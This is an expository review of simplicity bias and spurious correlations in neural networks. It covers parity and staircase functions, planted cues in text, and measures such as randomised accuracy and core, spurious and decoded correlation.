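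A learner that solved the equations by algebra would also show no simplicity bias on parity data. When λ is below 1, only the core parity fits every label, so with enough examples the learner would find it and ignore the spurious parity.

### The balance condition

The derivation of the mixture relies on f_c and f_s agreeing on half of all strings. They do whenever at least one is *balanced*, meaning it returns +1 on exactly half of its inputs. If f_c is balanced, it matches f_s half the time whatever f_s returns, because the core and spurious bits are independent in uniform data. Parities are always balanced, since flipping one of their bits reverses the result.

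Qiu and colleagues ask for both functions to be balanced, a stricter condition that prevents skewed labels. Suppose the core function is a parity but the spurious function returns +1 unless both of its bits are −1. The spurious function then returns +1 on three quarters of its inputs, so the label is +1 for three quarters of the strings where the two functions agree and one quarter of the strings where they disagree. At λ = 0.9, 70% of all labels would be +1, and a model could reach 70% accuracy without using the input. A balanced spurious function prevents this by keeping the core bits uniformly distributed, and a balanced core function does the same for the spurious bits.

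### Staircase functions

Parity offers no intermediate progress, which makes it an extreme model of learning. Qiu and colleagues therefore also use *staircase functions*, which add up products of increasing length:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d

To turn this sum into a two-way label, they threshold it: the output is +1 if the sum is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. With d = 3 and x₁ = +1, the outputs are:

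| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |

Changing x₁ to −1 flips the sign of every term and therefore of every output. The output equals x₁ in three rows out of four, so a learner that uses only this bit scores 75%, compared with 50% on a three-bit parity.

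The output is the majority vote of the terms, which behave like independent coin flips because each contains one bit that the previous terms lack. Every term has the same correlation with the output: 0.5 for three terms, about 0.31 for seven and 0.21 for 14. When d is odd, the vote cannot tie, so the function is balanced. When d is even, ties count as +1. Qiu and colleagues often use a core staircase of degree 14, which ties on about 21% of strings and so returns +1 on about 60% of them. With their balanced seven-bit spurious staircase, the mixture identity still holds, but the labels are uneven. In their harder version, the spurious staircase has degree ten, so neither function is balanced and the identity is only approximate.

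In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) used the same five-layer network and training settings to compare the plain ten-term staircase sum with a ten-bit parity, both on 30-bit strings. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no measurable progress on the parity. It learned the staircase's products in order of length. Once it had learned x₁, it needed only one new bit to learn x₁x₂, and so on up to the full ten-bit product. That last product is the same parity the network could not learn alone, so the shorter products must have made it learnable.

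Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, quantify this effect with a function's *leap*, the largest number of new bits that any product adds when the products are arranged in the most helpful order. A staircase has leap 1, and a k-bit parity has leap k. Adding x₁x₂ to the four-bit parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ lowers its leap from 4 to 2. They conjecture that training on fresh examples of n-bit strings takes about n steps for leap 1 and about n^(k−1) steps for a larger leap k. For 100-bit strings, this would mean about a hundred steps for a staircase of degree four and a million for a four-bit parity, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

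One experiment used 100-bit strings and labeled each with the sum of four products, taken over the first one, five, nine and 14 bits. The leaps, or the numbers of new bits each product added, were therefore 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the products one after another, with long stretches of little progress in between. Although the last product had 14 bits, the network never had to find more than five new ones at a time.

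Under this conjecture, the number of steps needed to learn a parity rises exponentially with its degree, because each additional bit multiplies that number by n. However, the conjecture assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as the string gets longer. For a ten-bit parity in 20 bits, it would predict about 500 billion steps, far more than Qiu's networks could have taken. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz also prove it only for some functions of normally distributed inputs, and with a modified training procedure.

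The claim that staircases can be learned in polynomial time is better supported for the plain sum than for the thresholded version. A 2021 theorem by Abbe and colleagues guarantees learning in time polynomial in the string length, the number of products and the range of their coefficients, when a specially designed network is trained one layer at a time. A plain staircase of degree d has d products, but thresholding adds more. The three-term example becomes ½(x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃), which has four, and a seven-term staircase has 64 after thresholding. Across odd degrees, the number doubles on average with each added bit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee learning in time polynomial in the degree. For the thresholded function, Qiu and colleagues rely mainly on experiments in which its learning curves were similar to those of the plain sum. *The Rich and the Simple* also uses thresholded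 staircases for both factors, with the lower degree for the spurious one.

### What counts as simple

The two-factor design requires a way to measure which factor is simpler, and researchers disagree about how to define simplicity. Shah and colleagues count the linear pieces in the decision boundary. A k-bit parity depends only on how many of its bits are −1, and the label alternates as this number goes from 0 to k, so k parallel cuts are enough to separate the classes.

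The ranking agrees with degree, but the number of linear pieces measures how complicated the finished classifier is, not how hard it is to find. Adding 20 irrelevant bits to a 20-bit string raises the number of possible four-bit sets from 4,845 to 91,390, but four cuts are still enough to compute a four-bit parity. Qiu and colleagues show that k + 1 hidden units with suitable weights can compute a k-bit parity, so a ten-bit parity needs only 11. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) likewise finds that a parity can be easy to represent once known and still require a much wider network to learn it from noisy gradients. Within a single coordinate, the number of pieces may track difficulty better, since Shah and colleagues note that gradient methods fail when there are many alternating bands.

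Another approach represents each factor as a single bit and adds noise to make one of them harder, but the noise also makes that factor less accurate. If a feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best guess from it is right only 84% of the time. Such a core feature could not define the label, and a cleaner spurious feature would be the better predictor, as colour was in Colored MNIST. In the Boolean data, degree controls difficulty and λ controls accuracy, so an experimenter can change either alone.

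By contrast, Shah and colleagues class their "noisy linear" feature as simple, even though 10% of the points lie in a middle region where the classes overlap completely. They do so because a single cut achieves 95% accuracy, the most this overlap allows.

Qiu and colleagues define simplicity by the time and pattern of learning under gradient training. On its own, this definition would make it circular to say that networks learn simple features quickly. Degree largely avoids this problem because the experimenter sets it before training, and the search argument gives an independent reason to expect higher degrees to be harder to learn. However, degree only ranks functions of the same type, so a degree-seven staircase may well be easier to learn than a degree-four parity.

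Paren lists several further definitions, including low frequency, the number of parameters a model needs, and the length of the shortest description, and expects them to agree in most practical cases. Parity is an exception, because a ten-bit parity can be described briefly by listing its ten positions, yet it has high frequency and is hard to learn. How hard a parity of a given degree is to learn also depends on the network. In Paren's experiments, transformers (the architecture behind most language models) did poorly on long parities even with plenty of data, whereas simpler fully connected networks kept improving as the data grew.

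## Parity and planted cues in text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An experimenter can adapt the parity design to text by writing each bit as a word, asking a question whose answer is the core parity, and adding other words whose pattern agrees with that answer at rate λ. The string below shows the earlier five-bit example in this form, with one irrelevant bit added. The core part is in bold and the spurious part is in italics.

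> **Levers: up, down, down.** *Lamps: red, red.* Door: open. Is the number of lowered levers even? Yes.

"Up" and "green" mean +1, and "down" and "red" mean −1. Two levers are down, so the core parity is +1 and the answer is "yes". Two lamps are red, so their parity is also +1, which makes this a majority string. Changing one red lamp to green would make it a minority string.

### What changes when bits become words

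A bit vector doesn't indicate which positions define the label, but the question above names the relevant levers. A model that understands English can therefore identify the task even at λ = 1. To make the model infer the rule from the examples, an experimenter can ask only "Yes or no?"

There appears to be no published dataset that combines a core parity and a spurious parity in ordinary words. Qiu and colleagues feed their 20 bits to a small network as a list of numbers. Most experiments on parity in transformers present each bit as a token, but the networks start from random weights and have a vocabulary of only two symbols. Only pretraining on ordinary text gives a model information about what "down" or "even" means, and planted-cue experiments with pretrained models mostly use core factors other than parity.

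*Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the two-symbol format. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so the paper appends the label to the n bits and treats the result as one sequence of n + 1 tokens. Each of the k relevant bits then equals the product of the label and the other k − 1 relevant bits, so the model can learn the same rule in several ways.

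The paper's data contain no spurious cue. Adding one would make part of the input predictable from the rest, and an ordinary language model trained to predict every next word could learn that pattern too. In the lever example at λ = 0.9, the product of all five core and spurious bits is +1 in 90% of strings, so the levers and the first lamp predict the last lamp before the question appears. Computing the training loss only on the answer prevents the model from learning this extra pattern.

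### Long parities and short ones

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. Each training set had 30,000 strings of 40 bits. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned it easily and transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the label was the parity of only four of the bits, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs memorised the training set and scored close to 50% on new strings.

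The full parity is harder for transformers even though there is only one possible set of 40 bits, so the number of possible sets can't explain the difficulty. The other relevant quantity is *sensitivity*, the number of bits that would each reverse the output if flipped on its own, averaged over all strings. A parity of all 40 bits has sensitivity 40, while a four-bit parity has sensitivity 4 however long the string is.

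*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of a long string only with very finely tuned weights. Hahn and Rofin measure *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. For long strings and wide networks with outputs of +1 or −1, their lower bound on sharpness is close to the share of bits that affect the label. The bound is about 1 for full parity, 0.5 for a parity of half the bits, and 0 for a parity of a fixed number of bits as the string grows.

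Their experiments fit this account. In transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose with length for full parity and stayed orders of magnitude lower for simpler functions, such as copying the first bit. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. However, the theorem concerns very long strings and describes the trained network, not the training process. Full parity is easier for an LSTM because it only needs to track whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear why an LSTM fails on the parity of four bits out of 40.

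An experimenter choosing a core parity for a transformer therefore has to consider both its degree and the length of the string. Qiu's typical setting has ten core bits out of 20. Keeping that proportion in much longer strings would make the core parity very sensitive, which is consistent with the trouble Paren's transformers had with parities of half the string. A core parity of fixed degree avoids this, but the relevant bits can still be hard to find. With five relevant bits out of 100, there are over 75 million possible sets, and Bhattamishra's transformers failed to generalise.

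A small fine-tuning set could also cause a failure unrelated to the spurious cue. With four relevant bits out of 40, 2,500 examples could be enough, but transformers trained on 1,000 overfitted in every run. An experimenter can rule out a shortage of data by first checking that the model learns the core parity with the same number of examples at λ = 0.5.

Transformers also learned the four-bit parity perfectly when 5% to 20% of the training labels were flipped. This robustness to wrong labels could be a disadvantage when there is a spurious cue. For a model that uses only the spurious bits, training at λ = 0.9 is the same as learning a parity with 10% of its labels flipped. The model can learn that parity and treat the minority examples as noise.

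*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) finds that transformers can learn some Boolean functions but not others when input bits are corrupted, and argues that the models' bias towards low sensitivity causes the failures. Typing errors in a text dataset could have a similar effect.

### Writing out the steps

A parity becomes much easier if the model writes intermediate results. For the levers, the training text could record after each lever whether the number lowered so far is even or odd, as in "even, odd, even". Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next lever. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the string is. When they trained a transformer to write these running parities, sharpness remained low even at lengths around 300.

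Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyse a version in which the steps form a tree. An eight-bit parity becomes four products of pairs, then two products of those results, then one final product. They prove a limit like that of Edelman and colleagues for training without intermediate steps. With slightly distorted gradients and a polynomial number of updates, such training can fail to beat chance when the degree grows in proportion to the string length. When the training data include the correct intermediate products, their one-layer transformer can learn in a single update any parity whose degree is a power of two. Without those products, it can still learn in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically, if extra data are used to check the steps for consistency.

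A single update is enough partly because Kim and Suzuki designed the network for this task. They fixed one layer in advance to convert the average of two bits into their product, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

When the text includes worked steps, degree no longer determines which factor is harder. A ten-bit core parity with worked steps may be easier to learn than a four-bit spurious parity without them, which would reverse the order of difficulty the experimenter intended. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could have the same advantage at test time.

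### Syn-Text

An alternative to parity is to let each latent factor choose words from its own list. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, do this in Syn-Text, a set of 1,000 artificial sentences, 800 of them for training. Each sentence has three yes-or-no attributes:

- The *causal* attribute selects fruit words (0) or flower words (1).
- The *confounding* attribute selects negative words such as "rotten" (0) or positive ones such as "awesome" (1).
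- The *spurious* attribute selects one group of film genres, such as "horror" and "crime" (0), or another, such as "comedy" and "romance" (1).

The program draws three words for each attribute and joins them, which gives sentences like "tulip rose daisy good awesome best comedy fantasy science". The causal and confounding attributes are independent coin flips, and together they set the probability of the label:

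| Causal words | Confounding words | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Negative | 1% |
| Fruit | Positive | 70% |
| Flowers | Negative | 30% |
| Flowers | Positive | 99% |

The spurious attribute has no effect on the label, but correlates with it through the confounding attribute, which the spurious attribute matches with probability κ. Kumar and colleagues vary κ from 0.5 to 0.99, which isn't the same as varying λ. The confounding attribute matches the label in 84.5% of sentences, so the spurious attribute matches the label in a fraction 0.155 + 0.69κ of sentences, or 77.6% at κ = 0.9.

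A harder version omits the confounding words. The causal words match the label only 64.5% of the time, so once κ exceeds about 0.71, a model is most accurate if it follows the film genre in every sentence, regardless of the fruit or flowers. As with colour in Colored MNIST, relying on genre here wouldn't be evidence of simplicity bias. Syn-Text's causal attribute also influences the label without defining it, so it is not strictly a core factor.

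Kumar and colleagues built Syn-Text to test a method that estimates each attribute's causal effect on the label and then trains a classifier to match these estimates. The genre's true effect is zero, but at κ = 0.9 their main estimator put it at 0.05 when the confounding words were present and 0.58 when they were missing. An unobserved confounder can therefore badly bias the estimates, although the method still produced the classifier least affected by a change of genre among those they compared.

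Kumar and colleagues also represent each sentence by the average of its pretrained word vectors, which discards word order. This does no harm when every attribute has its own words, but a sparse parity depends on the values at particular positions, which a classifier could not recover from the average.

### How easily a pretrained model can extract a cue

Degree is a poor guide to difficulty for a model already trained on language. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) instead measure how *extractable* each factor is. They train a classifier to detect that factor alone, on successively larger blocks of data, and add up the bits needed to communicate the labels given its predictions. This total, called the minimum description length, is low when the classifier becomes accurate with little data, meaning the factor is easy to extract.

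Lovering and colleagues first tested it without pretraining, using an LSTM and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious cue was the presence of the number 2. At first, half the sequences had both the cue and the core factor, and half had neither. They then replaced a share p of the sequences with ones containing only the cue, which makes λ equal to 1 − p. One minority group, sequences with the core factor but not the cue, never appears in training.

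When the core factor was the presence of the number 1, it was about as extractable as the cue, with a description length of 0.29 kilobits against the cue's 0.36. The network then made no errors with p at 0.1%, or about 200 counterexamples. When the core factor was that the first and last numbers matched, the description length was 398 kilobits, and the network failed even with a large share of counterexamples. Listing 200,000 yes-or-no labels takes only 200 kilobits, and the paper attributes the excess to overfitting. The measure is therefore better for ranking factors than as a literal length.

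Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned four pretrained language models, including BERT and GPT-2, on 20 sets of English sentences generated from grammars, and compared them with an LSTM that used pretrained word vectors. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, and the task was to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is acceptable, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, although both contain a negation. If negation usually accompanies acceptable sentences in training, a model can rely on the negation instead of the grammar. The more extractable the grammatical factor was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples models tended to need. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown this correlation to be causal.

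The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores instead of correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) added cues to film reviews and fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue them. In one task, a rating above 6 out of 10 called for positive text and a lower rating for negative text. The spurious cue was the word "review" before the rating. The model needed about 5% counterexamples to do well on prompts with only the spurious cue. It needed 50% in "whitespace_count", a task with a much less extractable core factor.

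At 50%, however, only a quarter of the training prompts contain the core factor. In the whitespace task, the model's reward fell sharply on prompts with both factors, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to always write negative text. It may therefore have had low error on counterexamples without learning the core factor. Adding only one kind of counterexample can replace one shortcut with another, which Qiu's symmetrical groups avoid.

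How easily a model can extract a feature also differs from whether it prefers to use that feature. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned language models on sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well, the text equivalent of λ = 1. It found that pretraining can give a model a preference for grammatical rules, but only with abundant data, even though models such as BERT already encode many grammatical features.

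More recent work plants cues in a wider range of tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) covers document question answering, school mathematics and instructions with constraints. In the document questions, for instance, answers containing a date may be correct more often in training, although the date is irrelevant. The paper compares training sets in which 10% or 90% of the data are spurious. These percentages are shares of altered data, so they do not directly give λ.

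### Tokens and meanings

Tokenisation can change a parity's difficulty without changing its definition. If an experimenter writes the four spurious bits as "0110", a tokeniser may treat them as a single token. The model can then memorise the parity of each of the 16 possible tokens instead of combining four bits. A core parity spread over ten separate words would remain difficult, so the gap in difficulty would be much wider than that between a four-bit and a ten-bit parity. Writing each bit as a separate word, and checking that it becomes one token, avoids this.

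Words also have meanings that the generator does not control. In Syn-Text, "horror" and "gore" correspond to the same value as "bad" and "rotten" when the spurious and confounding attributes agree. Pretrained word vectors probably place some of these words close together, so the two attributes may be linked by more than κ. Invented words would remove most such links, but also the prior knowledge that makes text worth studying. Natural text contains too many cues at once, and *UNMASK* (2026) identified ten in a single dataset.

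Parity is also unlike most questions people ask about text. Changing one word rarely reverses the sentiment of a review, and Bhattamishra and colleagues note that practical language tasks usually have much lower sensitivity than full parity. They found that transformers tended towards less sensitive solutions on Boolean data, but did not find this tendency on two sentiment datasets. Some meaningful tasks are closer to parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that the sensitivity of multiplication and of finding a median also grows in proportion to input length. Either task could provide a difficult core factor with a more familiar meaning.

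## Measuring which factor a model uses

Ordinary test data can't show which factor a model uses, so researchers break the correlation between the factors at test time and check which one the model's answers match. They can also examine the network's internal features, though these may not affect its answers.

### Replacing one half at random

Shah and colleagues measure reliance on a factor by replacing it with an independent draw. For the digit in a dominoes image, the procedure is as follows:

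1. Take a test image and its label.
2. Replace its digit with the digit from another test image, chosen at random.
3. Check whether the model still predicts the original label.

The share of correct answers is the *randomised accuracy*. If S is the part of the input x that changes, R is the rest, and x̄_S is the new draw for S, then:

S-randomised accuracy = P[f(x̄_S, x_R) = y]

When the two digits are equally common, a random draw gives the same digit half the time. A model that uses only the digit therefore scores 50% on this test, not 0%. The researcher then repeats the test with the vehicle half. If the score doesn't change, the vehicle doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

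Accuracy measures only whether the predicted class is correct, so it can miss a weak influence on the score. Suppose a model computes the score 5d + v, where d is +1 for the digit 1 and −1 for 0, and v is +1 for a truck and −1 for a car. It predicts "truck" when the score is positive. On data with λ = 1, trucks score 6 and cars score −6. With random vehicles, images labelled "truck" score 6 or 4 and images labelled "car" score −6 or −4, so every prediction is correct. With random digits, accuracy is exactly 50%. Judging by these two accuracies, the model appears to ignore the vehicle, although the vehicle changes every score.

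Shah and colleagues therefore also report *randomised AUC*, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve is made by ranking the test images by their score for "truck" and moving a cut-off down the list. Precision is the share of images above the cut-off that are trucks, and recall is the share of all trucks that are above it. With equally common classes, the area is 1 if every truck ranks above every car, and about 0.5 if the ranking is unrelated to the label.

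In the example, random digits give trucks scores of 6 or −4 and cars scores of 4 or −6. The ranking still favours trucks slightly, with an AUC of about 0.80 (if images with equal scores are ordered randomly). The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on dominoes had digit-randomised AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54, so any use of the vehicle must have been much weaker than in this example. The highest value, 0.54 ± 0.01, is consistent with a slight influence from the vehicle.

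Their third check compares the distribution of the scores before and after randomisation. This would show directly that the example model uses the vehicle, because some scores of 6 would become 4.

Randomising one factor at a time can still mislead when a model has several cues. A model that takes a majority vote of three perfect cues keeps its full accuracy when any one of them is random, because the other two still give the correct majority. Shah and colleagues avoid this by randomising all the complex features together, up to 249 of them in their artificial data.

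### Blanking out a half

The spurious factor can also be removed. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* replaces the digit with a black square and reports the resulting worst-group accuracy as "Core-Only". According to the paper, a network may still use the empty half. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so a black square may look more like a one. The example model might then classify every image as a truck, and its Core-Only accuracy on cars would be 0%. A random digit avoids this problem because the model always receives a familiar kind of image.

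Accuracy can also be much higher on blanked images than on the originals. On Waterbirds, a network trained with 95% agreement had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the birds were on plain grey. The paper found that the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the bird adds 2 to the correct class's score and the background subtracts 3, the network misclassifies the whole image but correctly classifies the bird on grey. Core-Only accuracy therefore measures how often the network is right when it has only the core factor, which doesn't show whether that factor outweighs a conflicting spurious one.

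### Core and spurious correlation

A more direct approach is to measure accuracy separately in the majority and minority groups. Suppose a model trained at λ = 0.95 is right on 99% of majority images and 40% of minority images, with no difference between cars and trucks. Its accuracy on new data with the same mix is:

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40% = 96.05%

The model's accuracy on balanced data is the average of the two percentages, 69.5%. Its digit-randomised accuracy is the same, because an independently drawn digit agrees with the vehicle half the time.

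Qiu and colleagues express the same information as two correlations. Let h(x) be the model's score and sgn(h(x)) its answer, +1 or −1. Averaging over balanced data, they define:

core correlation = E[f_c(x) · sgn(h(x))]

spurious correlation = E[f_s(x) · sgn(h(x))]

Each correlation equals twice the share of matches minus 1, as in the earlier formula 2λ − 1. The example model's answer matches the vehicle on 69.5% of balanced images, so the core correlation is 0.39. The answer matches the digit on 99% of majority images and on the 60% of minority images that the model gets wrong. The overall share is 79.5%, so the spurious correlation is 0.59.

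If g is the majority accuracy and m the minority accuracy, the core correlation is g + m − 1 and the spurious correlation is g − m. The table compares the example with three other possible models:

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy at λ = 0.95 | Core correlation | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the digit | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 | 1 |
| Worked example | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 0.39 | 0.59 |
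| Uses only the vehicle, but recognises it poorly | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.39 | 0 |
| Recognises every vehicle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The second and third models have the same core correlation for different reasons. One often bases its prediction on the digit, while the other ignores the digit but is bad at recognising vehicles. The spurious correlation distinguishes them, so papers should report both correlations.

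The two correlations aren't independent, however, because they sum to 2g − 1, which can't exceed 1. Once a model gets nearly all majority images right, any rise in its core correlation must come with an almost equal fall in its spurious correlation. A graph showing both changes therefore doesn't provide two separate pieces of evidence.

Qiu and colleagues describe the core correlation as "exactly the mean group accuracy", but by their own formula it is twice that accuracy minus 1. They also say that the core correlation closely matches worst-group accuracy, which is true when the majority accuracy is near 100% and the two minority groups are equally hard. In the example, the core correlation is 0.39 and the worst-group accuracy is 40%. But a model that guesses has a core correlation of 0 and a worst-group accuracy of about 50%, so the two measures don't match early in training on parity data.

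For more than two classes, Qiu and colleagues measure correlation as the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, so zero no longer means "unrelated". With five equally common classes, guessing gives 20% matches and 80% mismatches, which is a correlation of −0.6.

Averages can also hide a difference between the classes. If the example model were right on 70% of trucks with a 0 but only 10% of cars with a 1, both correlations would stay the same, but worst-group accuracy would fall from 40% to 10%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore worth reporting as well. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports it, and *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports the equivalent worst-group error.

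A high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a model ignores the spurious factor. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) raises this doubt about a corrected classifier for skin lesions, where the spurious cue is a patch visible in some images. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. To check whether the classifier still used the patch, the paper also inspected its weights and the image regions that activated it.

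### Decoded correlation

The measures so far concern a model's output. *Decoded correlation* measures what a new linear classifier can recover from the model's last-layer features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer turns them into an answer. Qiu and colleagues calculate it at the end of every epoch:

1. Take a validation set of n examples in which all groups are the same size.
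2. Draw 2,000 examples from it, or half of the set if that is fewer, and record the network's features for each.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the core factor from these features. The network itself does not change.
4. Draw another sample of the same size and record its features.
5. Calculate the correlation between the core factor and the new classifier's answers on this second sample.

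Repeating steps 3 to 5 with the spurious factor as the target gives the decoded spurious correlation. The data in step 1 must be balanced because, at λ = 0.95, a classifier could predict the vehicle with 95% accuracy from features that represent only the digit.

With 2,000 test examples, uninformative features typically show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. Splitting the 1,998-image *HSFM* validation set described earlier in half would leave 999 images for testing and raise this to about 0.03. Small changes from one epoch to the next may therefore be noise.

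A factor can be present in the features without affecting any answer. If the last layer of the 5d + v model receives d and v as separate features, its answers always follow the digit, so its core correlation is 0 and its spurious correlation is 1. A new classifier can put all its weight on v, so the decoded core correlation is 1. The decoded spurious correlation is also 1, because a high decoded correlation for one factor doesn't limit the other, as it does with ordinary correlations. In one dominoes network, Qiu and colleagues recovered the vehicle with a correlation of 0.80 and the digit with a correlation of 1. Both factors were therefore available, but we can't tell from these correlations which one determined the network's answers.

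Even a high decoded correlation doesn't prove that the network learned the factor in training. Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), tested untrained networks. They recovered shape and texture from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, with over 60% accuracy on one dataset, where guessing would give 4.3%. They recovered colour perfectly on another. Experiments therefore need an untrained network as a baseline, and a separate control for features that transfer from the spurious task. The baseline matters most for the digit in dominoes, since a linear classifier can tell zeros from ones using the raw pixels.

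A low decoded correlation is also ambiguous, because the factor may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or only in an earlier layer. Hermann and Lampinen found that decoding accuracy fell through AlexNet's later, fully connected layers. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) therefore uses features from all layers.

The classifier's settings can matter too. Qiu and colleagues use the default settings of a standard software package and report that adjusting them helps only marginally. *Last Layer Re-Training* instead chooses among four strengths of a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. It reports worst-group accuracy rather than correlation. Its decoded accuracy of 90% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.8 if accuracy were the same in every group.

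### Choosing models on balanced data

Every training run involves settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, which researchers usually choose by comparing scores on validation data. The mix of groups in those data can change the apparent strength of the shortcut. Compare the worked example with a second model, trained with different settings:

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Validation at λ = 0.95 | Balanced validation |
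|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 69.5% |
| Different settings | 94% | 80% | 93.3% | 87% |

The first model scores higher on ordinary validation data, but the second scores higher on balanced data. A researcher who selects on balanced data would therefore report a minority accuracy of 80% for standard training, although someone unaware of the spurious factor would have chosen the first model, whose minority accuracy is 40%.

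*Last Layer Re-Training* notes that the competing methods it reviews all tune their settings on validation data rich in minority examples, even those that need no group labels for training. Qiu and colleagues call it impractical to assume such data are available, and point out that published results therefore usually describe models with the best possible settings. For a study of simplicity bias, the safer choice is validation data with the same λ as the training data. Shah and colleagues did this for 180 combinations of settings in their experiment with a noisy simple feature.

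### Variation between runs

Training runs can also differ because of their random starting weights. On parity data, Qiu and colleagues found large differences between runs when both λ and the degree of the spurious parity were high. With a fixed training set, many runs ended with a low core correlation. Staircase functions gave much more consistent results.

An average can mislead in such cases. If 15 of 30 runs learn the core parity perfectly and the other 15 learn nothing about it, the mean core correlation is 0.5, a value that no run produced. Three such runs would have a 25% chance of all succeeding or all failing, which would hide the variation. Qiu and colleagues used 30 runs per setting for their main comparisons of learning speed.

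Worst-group accuracy on image data can also vary between runs. In the five-class Colored MNIST experiments of *Last Layer Re-Training*, its standard deviation over three runs was 1.0 percentage point without a correlation and 7.2 points at 90% agreement.

### When the core factor has a ceiling

Models can reach a perfect core correlation on parity data, but not on most dominoes sets. For example, GoogLeNet's 95.4% accuracy on vehicles alone corresponds to a core correlation of about 0.91. In Qiu's dominoes experiments, the core correlation stayed well below 0.9. Qiu's measure of learning speed is the number of epochs needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95, so it would be undefined in those experiments.

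Researchers can also estimate the ceiling by training on balanced data instead of on the core half alone. Qiu and colleagues did this with a harder dominoes set, in which the core factor is cat or dog and the spurious factor is car or truck. Training on balanced data gave a core correlation of only 0.70, out of a maximum of 1, and training at λ = 0.95 gave 0.375. The spurious correlation therefore lowered the core correlation by a little under half. Fixed training sets can impose a ceiling on Boolean data too. On a hard staircase task with 60,000 examples, balanced training reached only 0.76.

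The estimate also depends on whether the spurious factor remains in the images. On Waterbirds, a network trained on balanced data had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on ordinary test images, while one trained and tested on birds without backgrounds reached 95.5%. Training at 95% agreement gave 73.8%, which is 18.1 points below the first network and 21.7 points below the second. The first comparison better isolates the effect of the correlation, because the 21.7-point gap also includes the difficulty of finding a bird against a distracting background.

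## Simplicity bias: when models use only the easiest factor

Shah and colleagues made the first dominoes images to test how strongly networks prefer an easy factor over a harder one that is about as informative. The networks they trained used the digit and ignored the vehicle. They found the same preference in purely numerical data and proved it for one simple type of network. Later papers extended the theory and looked for ways to make networks use the harder factor.

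### One easy coordinate against many hard ones

The number datasets combine the linear coordinates described earlier with k-slab coordinates, where the classes alternate in k bands. The main dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. A second dataset has one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab ones. The gap between neighbouring bands is 0.2 on every coordinate, so the easy coordinate doesn't benefit from a wider gap. Shah and colleagues also rotate the data at random, which spreads each coordinate over all 50 inputs.

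They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on both datasets and then randomised parts of the test inputs. Randomising the easiest coordinate reduced the AUC from 1 to about 0.5, the value for guessing, while randomising the other 49 together left it at 1.00. In the fully connected networks, randomising those 49 hardly changed even the output scores, which rules out the kind of weak influence that accuracy and AUC can miss.

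The networks could learn the hard coordinates, since those trained on the same number of examples without the easy coordinate reached 100% accuracy using the rest. But when the easy coordinate was present, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only that one, even with 249 hard coordinates beside it. The effect also appeared with just one linear and one seven-slab coordinate. Randomising the linear one lowered the AUC to 0.51, while randomising the seven-slab one left it at 1.00.

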